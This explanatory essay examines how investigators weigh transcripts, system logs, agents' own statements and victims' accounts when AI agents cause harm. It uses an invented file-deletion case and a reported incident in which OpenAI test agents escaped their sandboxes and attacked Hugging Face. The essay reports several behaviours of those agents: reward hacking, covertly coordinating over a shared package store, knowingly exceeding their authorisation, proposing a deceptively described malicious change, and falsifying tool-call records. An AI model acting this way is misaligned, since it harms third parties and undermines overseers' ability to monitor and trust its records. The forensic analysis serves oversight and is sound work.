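# Whose Account Counts When Investigating Harms Caused by AI Agents

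## What an investigation has to establish, and who can speak to it

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can act on computers or in the world over many steps. People use agents to write code, answer email, make purchases and tidy files. When an agent harms someone, an investigator has to work out how the harm happened. The evidence comes from the software that ran the agent, the model itself, the companies that built and deployed the agent, and the people it harmed, and these sources sometimes conflict.

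*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that policy bodies such as the OECD and the EU mostly count only harm that has already occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near misses.

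Losing files is a modest but real harm. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folder entries that point to other folders. An engineer can test whether a program follows junctions when it deletes, but there is no equally simple test for whether an agent was careless.

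### One deletion from start to finish

In an invented case, an accountancy firm runs an office agent that has access to its file server. One of the firm's clients, a furniture maker, sends in documents through a web portal, which saves them in a folder called Uploads. On a Monday afternoon, an employee types an instruction telling the agent to clear the old drafts out of the furniture maker's folder.

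The model first writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. It writes that the Drafts folder holds superseded versions of accounts the firm has already filed, so removing it is safe. The agent then makes a tool call, which consists of an action taken through software and the output it returns. The action is a command to delete Drafts and everything in it, and the output is only a success code. The agent tells the employee that the old drafts are gone. The firm's software stores the whole sequence as the transcript of the run.

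The file server's own log lists 212 deletions under the agent's account within two seconds, 181 in Drafts and 31 in Uploads. Years earlier, somebody had put a link to Uploads inside Drafts, and the delete command followed it. Nobody at the firm reads the server's log, because nothing seems to have gone wrong. Eleven days later, the furniture maker needs some signed delivery receipts for an insurance claim, opens the portal and finds Uploads empty. The client phones the firm, the employee asks the agent what happened, and the agent replies that it carelessly deleted the folder without checking what was in it.

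### Four questions

An investigator has to establish what happened, what caused it, what the agent thought it was doing, and how serious the harm was.

Establishing what happened means identifying the files, commands and times involved. The server's log lists the path of every deleted file. The transcript contains one command and a success code, and an investigator who had only the transcript would conclude that the agent had deleted the drafts, as instructed.

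Cause is harder to establish, because several answers are true at once. There was the link, and the command followed links. The firm had given the agent permission to delete client uploads. The employee's instruction was loose, and the developer's training may have left the model inclined to delete a folder without listing its contents. If any one of these had been absent, the receipts might have survived. The server's log suggests that the link played a part, since 31 of the paths lie outside the folder that the agent named, but it doesn't show whether the training did. It also doesn't rule out prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a document so that the model will treat it as an instruction. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) points out that without traces of an agent's decisions, investigators struggle to tell prompt injection from harmful misoperation after the fact.

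An investigator can ask what the agent took itself to be doing without crediting the model with a mind. The question is which description of the task fits the agent's outputs and behaviour, "removing superseded drafts" or "removing the client's receipts". If the first fits, the firm should fix the way its tools handle links; if the second fits, it should probably stop using the agent. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and regard recorded reasoning as the closest available approximation to an agent's intent. They also sort each action by origin: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The removal of the 181 drafts counts as directly instructed. The removal of the 31 uploads doesn't fit any category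 well, since nobody asked for it and nothing in the reasoning suggests that the agent set out to do it. This analysis assumes that the recorded reasoning matches what produced the behaviour, a property that researchers call faithfulness.

The server's log is almost no help in judging how serious the loss was. More drafts were lost than receipts, but the drafts had no value. Only the furniture maker knows that the receipts were the sole copies and that the insurer's deadline falls on Friday. Official forms can miss someone like the furniture maker, who never used the agent. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template for incident reports asks narrowly about affected users, while the OECD's framework covers a wider range of people and organisations. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3%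 of incidents, although those humans may not have been the ones harmed.

| Source in the invented case | What happened | What caused it | What the agent took itself to be doing | How serious it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's instruction | Nothing | Loose wording | The task it received | Nothing |
| Recorded reasoning | Nothing on the effects | No sign of a check on the folder | Removing superseded drafts | Nothing |
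| Tool call and output | One command, one success code | The exact command | The folder it targeted | Nothing |
| File server's log | 212 files, with paths and times | A hint of the link | Nothing | A count of files |
| Agent's later explanation | A deleted folder | "Carelessness", untested | An untested claim | Nothing |
| Client's account | Missing receipts, found on day eleven | Nothing | Nothing | Sole copies, a looming deadline |

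Who should pay is a separate question. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for systems that record what groups of agents do. It distinguishes what happened, what caused it and who is answerable, and holds that each needs its own standard of evidence. Who is answerable depends on law and contract as well as fact. The furniture maker might have a good claim against the firm even if nobody finds out why the model skipped the check.

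### The parties and their evidence

The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is the company or person that configured and ran the agent, here the accountancy firm. Sometimes one company is both developer and operator. An affected party is anyone the agent's actions harmed or targeted, here the furniture maker. An independent investigator is none of these.

Each party starts with different evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of agents build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and that those who deploy the agents configure it for their own setting and protect it from tampering. The affected party has no comparable guidance on what to record and usually has no such logs.

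Investigators with different access to evidence can therefore reach different conclusions about the same event. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe an invented financial assistant that steers customers towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which holds the training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant can show from its logs that a suspect document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a finding of medium confidence. An outside regulator can demonstrate that the assistant behaves harmfully but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs. The example only illustrates the problem, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun plausibly conclude from it that the evidence that best explains an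 incident is often the hardest to reach for the party first affected.

Evidence also differs in when it was created and on whose machines. Transcripts, configuration files and system logs (records that software makes of what happened) date from the run, before anyone had a dispute to win, but they can be incomplete or lost. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps its transcripts but deletes runtime log files more than 24 hours old, so the logs from the run could already have been gone when the furniture maker phoned on day eleven.

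Accounts given afterwards include the employee's recollection, the firm's statement to its client and the agent's later explanation, which is whatever the model writes when asked about its conduct after the act. A person or company giving such an account knows what is at stake. The model's answer raises a different problem because it is newly generated text that may not reflect what produced the deletion. Sardianos and colleagues treat all of an agent's accounts of its own reasoning, including those it writes as it works, as artifacts that need explaining, not as testimony, and give them no weight as proof of cause. Their rule still allows investigators to use the recorded reasoning as evidence of what the agent took itself to be doing.

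Other people's systems also hold traces. The furniture maker's mailbox still has the portal's confirmation of each upload, which neither the agent nor the firm can edit. The file server's log is only partly independent, because the agent does not write it but the firm controls the machine.

### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues offer the most developed scheme for working out causes from evidence. They draw on safety research in fields such as aviation, where one standard classification traces accidents from the crew's unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

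System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. These are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are specific to a deployment. They include how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it. Excessive access to tools is one such factor, and the accountancy firm gave its agent too much.

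Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carried out the task, and the framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They are the most immediate causes of the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. Deleting Drafts without noticing the link would count as a failure of observation. Ezell and colleagues stress that these categories describe observable flaws in output and behaviour and do not imply that the agent has human-like mental states.

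The groups call for different information:

- For system factors, investigators need the system prompt, the scaffolding's logs, and the developer's documentation and record of changes.
- For contextual factors, they need the user's prompt, the outside material that the agent read, and details of each tool, including its permissions, its state and its errors.
- For cognitive errors the choice narrows to the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. These three also bear on the other two groups.

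Rerunning an incident takes more: the exact model version, its settings and access to the system.

Ezell and colleagues' worked example shows how much their method can establish from limited evidence. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public advisories, they could identify a system factor, scaffolding that filtered neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and a contextual factor, the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. They could not determine which of two cognitive errors occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Deciding between these would require activity logs and reasoning that the advisories omit.

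But more information would not always settle the matter. The framework generates hypotheses and links each to the relevant information, but it has no rule for sources that conflict. This gap matters most for cognitive errors, where the evidence is narrowest and relies on reasoning that, as Ezell and colleagues warn, is not always faithful. In the accountancy case, the recorded reasoning gives grounds for thinking the deletion was safe, while the later explanation is a confession of carelessness. An investigator can classify both as "observation", but the framework provides no way to decide which to believe.

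### What it means for a source to dominate

A source dominates on a question if it settles that question when the sources disagree. The investigator accepts its answer and tries to explain why the others differ. The agent reported that it had removed the old drafts, but the server's log lists 31 deleted files that were not drafts. The log dominates on which files were deleted, so the investigator would accept its list rather than look for a compromise between the two accounts.

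In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that before reading any records, the auditor must fix the exact claim and the policy behind it, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each of them, and the rule for deciding. In their constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its policy requires a grant, which is a permission that a person approves beforehand and a separate authorisation server records. On 6 March the firm's agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's chat interface has logged a confirmation by the user and the mail gateway has logged the delivery, but the authorisation server holds no grant. The server's log prevails over the confirmation because the policy requires a grant, and a click in the agent's interface is not one. This email is enough to contradict the firm's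 claim. To support the claim, the firm would need evidence covering every external email in the period, from a record that the agent does not write.

The result depends on the server's log being complete. For another email in the example, the firm has lost the relevant hour of that log in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues call this case "undecidable", because a grant missing from the surviving records may once have existed. Whether a source is dominant also depends on the question. Even with all three logs intact, an auditor could not tell what the user who clicked "confirm" understood.

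In the accountancy case, the recorded reasoning may not be good enough evidence of what the agent thought it was doing, even though it is the best available, because there is hardly any other evidence on that question.

Complete system logs are the obvious candidate for the best source on all four questions, but the furniture maker's receipts suggest that even complete logs would not be enough to establish how serious the harm was. An invented case cannot test this, because whoever invents it also decides what every source contains.

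## One incident, four accounts: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Some of the agents in the test got out onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The four accounts of the intrusion draw on partly different evidence and disagree on several points.

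The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access, and it switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network that all of them shared. They used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They then took over an outside sandbox, which a customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

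Hugging Face, the affected party, published the first account. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system running on an unidentified model. The company published a technical timeline later that month, and Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. OpenAI, the developer and operator, released a technical report on August 26.

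The independent investigators published on the same day. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises. They studied about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another. This material also contains the fourth account, the agents' own words. The public can read it only through excerpts and METR's paraphrases.

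| Point | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR | Agents' own words | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agents | Unknown on July 16 | Its own, as it learned on July 20 | OpenAI's, about 95% of them on one unreleased model | Nothing | Matching credentials in both companies' records |
| Dates | July 9 to 13 | Break-in July 11 to 13, first agent messages in May | Mainly July 7 to 13 | Scattered clock readings | System logs on both sides |
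| Number of agents | "The agent", working through many sandboxes | Many agents, two models | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 in the attack | Perhaps hundreds | Transcripts, given a broad definition of taking part |
| Motive | Stealing test solutions | Finding solutions online | Mostly learning how the scorer worked | Both, often without a clear plan | Recorded reasoning, though not conclusively |
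| Early warnings | Nothing | May 26, June 27, July 5 | The July 5 investigation, with OpenAI's response outside its remit | Nothing | OpenAI's own admission |
| Customer data | Five datasets and some search metadata | Private datasets and archives | Not assessed | Finds shared with other agents | Hugging Face's platform logs |
| Falsified records | Nothing | No effect on the logs its monitors see | About 7% of transcripts | Reports of success | Unresolved |

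### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face had logs of thousands of the attacker's actions but could not tell who the attacker was. In its July disclosure, it wondered whether the model was a commercial model that someone had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither guess was right, because OpenAI was running its own models, and a research prototype that the company never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

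OpenAI didn't know either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. The attack on Hugging Face had ended by then, and the alert concerned a separate, ongoing intrusion by agents into OpenAI's systems. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same outside account in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it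 was responsible.

SC Media had reported an earlier account from OpenAI, in which the company discovered the incident internally and then connected with Hugging Face, which was already investigating. OpenAI did find the alert internally, but the alert did not point to Hugging Face. Linking the two required records from both companies and happened a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

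### What the agents did, and when

While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs that the agents had left on the outside sandbox. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face then matched the actions to its own platform logs. This was a useful check because the attackers had controlled the sandbox and could have altered the logs there, while the platform logs came from a different company's machines.

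noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. July 11, when the agents spread through Hugging Face's network, accounts for 7,677 of the actions, more than any other two days put together.

The other accounts put the main steps at almost the same times. METR says an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on July 10, and OpenAI's table of events lists 09:41. An agent first tricked a Hugging Face server into giving up private information at about 04:40 on July 11 according to METR, and at 04:38 according to OpenAI. An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server that afternoon, at about 16:00 according to METR and 16:07 according to OpenAI. The agreement is reassuring, but the accounts are not fully independent, because METR got its transcripts from OpenAI and relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical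 details of the attack.

Some smaller discrepancies remain. METR says the agent that found the credentials had two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14 valid ones. Hugging Face's login records could presumably show which number is right. OpenAI says agents first ran code on the outside sandbox at 08:30 on July 9, but Hugging Face's reconstruction starts six hours earlier. The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face counted submissions to the service on that sandbox as well as commands, since its summary mentions both.

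Hugging Face has the best evidence on the extent of the damage, because it knows which data belonged to customers. It had not finished checking by July 16. According to the later summary in Schneier, the customer content that the agents accessed consisted of five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The agents also read operational metadata connected with search queries. OpenAI can add that, inside Hugging Face's systems, its agents downloaded four private code repositories and ran code on 41 production machines that process datasets. METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise.

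### How many agents took part

Hugging Face's summary of its timeline refers to "the agent", in the singular. Its first disclosure describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, not of agents. The attack probably looked this way from outside, since the agents worked through a shared base and many of them could be mistaken for a single intruder.

Individual agents can be told apart by their transcripts, and METR counted each run of a model as one agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 took part in the message board on Artifactory, and about 700 of those later joined the attack. METR estimates that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

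The figure of 700 depends on what counts as joining the attack. METR used a model to search every transcript for agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or clearly supported the attack, such as by looking for exposed credentials online. An agent that only searched for credentials would therefore count, and METR notes that some agents may have taken part only briefly. So 700 is a fair estimate of how many agents contributed, but far fewer may have run a command on a Hugging Face machine.

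A narrower figure better shows how readily agents joined the attack. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, which contain no trace of an agent that read about the attack and stayed out of it.

### What the agents were after

The accounts differ most on motive. Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the test solutions. OpenAI also says the agents looked for solutions online, and treats the episode as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. METR found that most agents were trying to find out how the scoring program decided whether an agent had passed.

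According to METR, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. They did not simply submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the scorer and for information about it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, calls the attack on Hugging Face an offshoot of that effort.

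Many of the agents also had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, because the vulnerability they had to use did not lead to the flag. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An agent would have had little use for a stolen solution if its task had no legitimate one.

METR's figures on motive are less decisive than its explanation. It had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and label every motive expressed in their reasoning. They found that 97 agents showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, while 21 wanted to help other agents. A clear gap between the top two motives appeared only when the analysts had to pick a primary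 motive for each agent. They chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. It also considers the two leading motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's transcript for what it revealed about scoring.

Hugging Face's inference was reasonable given its evidence. An intruder would have targeted datasets connected with the benchmark whether it wanted solutions or clues about the scorer, so the files taken don't show which it was looking for. But OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and also described the aim as finding solutions. Its description may be broader, because fooling the scorer and stealing answers are both reward hacking. METR's version is better supported, mainly because the agents already had flags, but the 60% figure is uncertain.

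The agents' own words show that their aims could be vague. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server reasoned that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task" and help the "broader ecosystem", and noted that even logs of failed attempts might contain something new. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing.

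The agents' reasoning is much clearer on whether they recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack went beyond its task but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third judged the activity malicious and did not take part. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of reasoning and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, a misunderstanding that server logs could not have ruled out.

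The agents were often wrong about the world outside their own reasoning. OpenAI had never set up a scorer that read transcripts, so according to METR, the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they already held. Some thought Hugging Face hosted part of the scorer or the programs they were meant to attack, and METR could not work out why. The agent that started the main message board wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently unaware that its own message had drawn them in.

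### The warnings before July 19

OpenAI says it detected the suspicious activity on July 19, but its report also describes earlier signs. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for network services that might accept a connection. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

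On July 4, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at this stage that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. Its own responders had identified the board on June 27. Both statements can be true if the finding never reached the leaders. OpenAI also says that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The phrase "detected on July 19" is accurate only for the alert that led OpenAI to Hugging Face.

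Nobody outside OpenAI can do much to check this part of the story. Hugging Face could not see OpenAI's network in June. METR's remit covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response, and METR saw only one transcript from before the July 6 rebuild. OpenAI assured METR that no critical steps towards the incident occurred in the gap between June 26 and July 6. But OpenAI's own table lists agents gaining lasting control of Artifactory on June 29. OpenAI presumably didn't count this step because the rebuild removed that access.

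The June 27 alert is still believable because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a warning it failed to act on, but this doesn't show that the list of warnings is complete.

### Gaps in the record

METR's findings changed as it obtained more transcripts. It started with about 80 that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285 that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, METR took 15 messages about the attack from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. It found three, and OpenAI found six after a more thorough search. A larger sample suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

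OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI had searched simply for agents that used the main board. METR repeated its test with 100 random messages and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them. It linked six more to an agent, or to a script that an agent had written, but could not trace the last one. METR therefore estimates that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

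Most of the transcripts are missing small parts, because resets of the agents' computing environments erased recent stretches and some transcripts end too early. METR estimates that its transcripts contain a little over 90% of board activity. In one transcript, the agent finds messages it wrote before a reset and writes in its reasoning that it does not remember sending them.

METR found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The cases it found were only small tests, but it cannot rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, yet METR found the falsified entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. They could both be right if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but neither account shows that they do.

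Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By then they had gained administrator access to Artifactory, which would have made it easier for them to edit or delete messages. METR saw agents try to do so and saw none succeed, but it had no transcripts from the final days before the copy. The copy also leaves out messages that agents sent elsewhere, including in other parts of Artifactory, though METR thinks these were only a small share of the traffic.

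Names on the board were also unreliable, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13 one agent announced that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages from 19 agents. METR could check who had written most messages by tracing them back to the transcripts.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. METR looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To check the method, it hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the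 method's accuracy because known times cluster together, and METR warns of errors of hours where they are sparse or near the ends of a transcript. The estimates are precise enough to follow the attack through a day, but they may not show which of two agents had an idea first.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three researchers could not read them in their six days on site. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run AI analysts, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts searched the transcripts, labelled behaviour and wrote summaries, often delegating parts of the work to other agents, and produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers read many messages and selected passages themselves, but METR acknowledges that it had to defer substantially to the analysts.

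The analysts made mistakes, some of which METR took a while to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and a later search for tampering still missed the falsification by the agent that had founded the main board. METR therefore considers the count of 96 too low. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, but only three to six were genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone.

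METR also found that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

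This bias is more likely to distort judgements about motive and deceit than the tracing of messages to their authors, which a researcher can check against the transcripts. METR reports that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from people. An analyst that sides with the agents would tend to report this even if it were false. OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers, but it was studying its own agents' records, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

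Another problem with the choice of analyst was that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR saw no specific instance of it lying in its analysis but could not rule out the possibility. METR also worried that reading the transcripts might make the analysts more inclined to collude with other agents. Running the same searches with a model from another developer would have been a useful check on both the bias and the risk of collusion.

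Hugging Face used another developer's model because the commercial models it tried first had blocked its requests, not out of caution. The logs were full of real attack commands, which triggered those models' safeguards. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

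## System logs: what they show and what they miss

Most of what investigators know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from system logs. A single action by an agent can leave entries in several logs, written by different programs on different machines. How much investigators should trust an entry depends largely on who could have changed it.

### Four records of one deletion

In the accountancy case, the agent's command to delete the Drafts folder could leave a record in four places.

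| Record | What writes it | What it holds about the deletion | Whether the agent could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The firm's agent software | The instruction, the reasoning, the command and the success code | Yes, if it can write to the folder where the software saves transcripts |
| Tool-call log | The program that runs commands for the agent | The exact command, its start and end times, and its full output | Often, because this program tends to run on the agent's own machine |
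| File server's log | The server that stores the files | 212 paths with times, and the account that deleted them | Only with administrator rights on the server |
| Network log | A firewall or switch between the two machines | A connection, its time and the amount of data | Only by breaking into the network equipment |

The transcript is the only record that contains the employee's instruction, but it is also among the easiest for the agent to alter. The network log is the hardest to alter but contains the least information, because encryption usually hides the content of the traffic.

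The transcript and the tool-call log overlap, but they can differ because the transcript holds the text the model received, and the scaffolding may have shortened a tool's output before passing it on. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component so investigators can see what each one contributed. They mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. An investigator with only the transcript might blame the model for this failure.

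A record is good evidence of an event if the record would have been different without the event. The file server writes a deletion entry when it deletes a file, so such an entry would rarely appear otherwise. An agent that can edit its transcript could insert a successful tool call that never ran, as agents did in the Hugging Face case. A success code in that transcript is therefore weaker evidence than the server's entry. Agreement between the transcript and the agent's report to the employee adds little, because the agent could have written both.

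If the furniture maker sued, this log would carry less weight than a record on a third company's machines, because the firm controls the server. The log also records only the account, so if the employee and the agent share a login, it cannot show which of them deleted the files.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows why records kept outside the model are worth reading. Three versions of its model, Claude, had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. A log of outgoing connections would have shown this, whatever the model believed. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Neither of the two organisations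 that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion, so their own logs had not alerted them either.

### Incomplete logs

Some facts never enter a log. Ezell and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent whose log consists of page snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. They recommend that developers also record a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. In the accountancy case, a listing of the Drafts folder from just before the deletion would have shown the link to Uploads.

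Other records last only for a limited time. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The furniture maker's call on day eleven would fall within a 30-day limit, but many harms take longer to discover. Duties to keep logs could lengthen these periods, with some loss of privacy for users.

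Investigators can look for gaps by comparing one layer of records with another. Every deletion that the server lists under the agent's account should match a command in the transcript, and every command should have some effect on the server. A mismatch shows roughly when and where to look, though not what is missing. The method fails if both records were lost together, for instance because they were on a machine that the firm has since wiped.

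### Altered logs

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in the four incidents it has now assessed. But the falsified records in the Hugging Face case show that investigators cannot assume the same of every agent, and people also have reasons to edit logs. Keeping a log on a machine the agent cannot write to prevents the agent from altering it. A hash chain makes later changes detectable, whoever makes them.

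A hash function turns any text into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each log entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number of files in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits, using 0 as the previous fingerprint for the first entry.

| Entry in the file server's log | Calculation | Fingerprint |
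|---|---|---|
| 1. Deleted 181 files from Drafts | 3 × 0 + 181 = 181 | 81 |
| 2. Deleted 31 files from Uploads | 3 × 81 + 31 = 274 | 74 |
| 3. Saved 4 files to Invoices | 3 × 74 + 4 = 226 | 26 |

After the third entry, the server sends the latest fingerprint, 26, to an outside company. A month later, somebody at the firm changes the 31 in the second entry to 0. The calculation now gives 243, so the fingerprint should be 43, but the log still has 74. The forger can replace 74 with 43, but then the third fingerprint should be 33 (3 × 43 + 4 = 133), not 26. If the forger changes that as well, the log is consistent again, and only the 26 held by the outside company exposes the edit. Without an outside copy, a forger who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain or cut off its last entries without leaving a mismatch.

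The toy rule is easy to cheat because only the last two digits count. For example, changing 31 to 131 leaves the fingerprint at 74. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produce much longer fingerprints and are designed to make it infeasible to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

Even a perfect hash function cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was written. Suppose a fault in the server's software had made it write 0 for Uploads on the day of the deletion. The fingerprints would have been 81, 43 and 33, the outside company would have received 33, and every later check would have passed. In Britain, faulty records from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system helped to convict hundreds of innocent people.

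Matching fingerprints also don't show what a record left out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment and restored each one five times. Each state's copies had identical hashes and behaved identically, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the environment's tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number generator that decided which tool calls failed.

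### Missing context

The file server's log shows that the agent's account deleted 31 client uploads, but not whether anyone had authorised the deletion. The server allowed it because the account had permission to delete files there, but that permission does not mean anyone had told the agent to delete these files. To judge whether the deletion was authorised, an investigator needs the employee's instruction, the firm's policy and perhaps its contract with the client.

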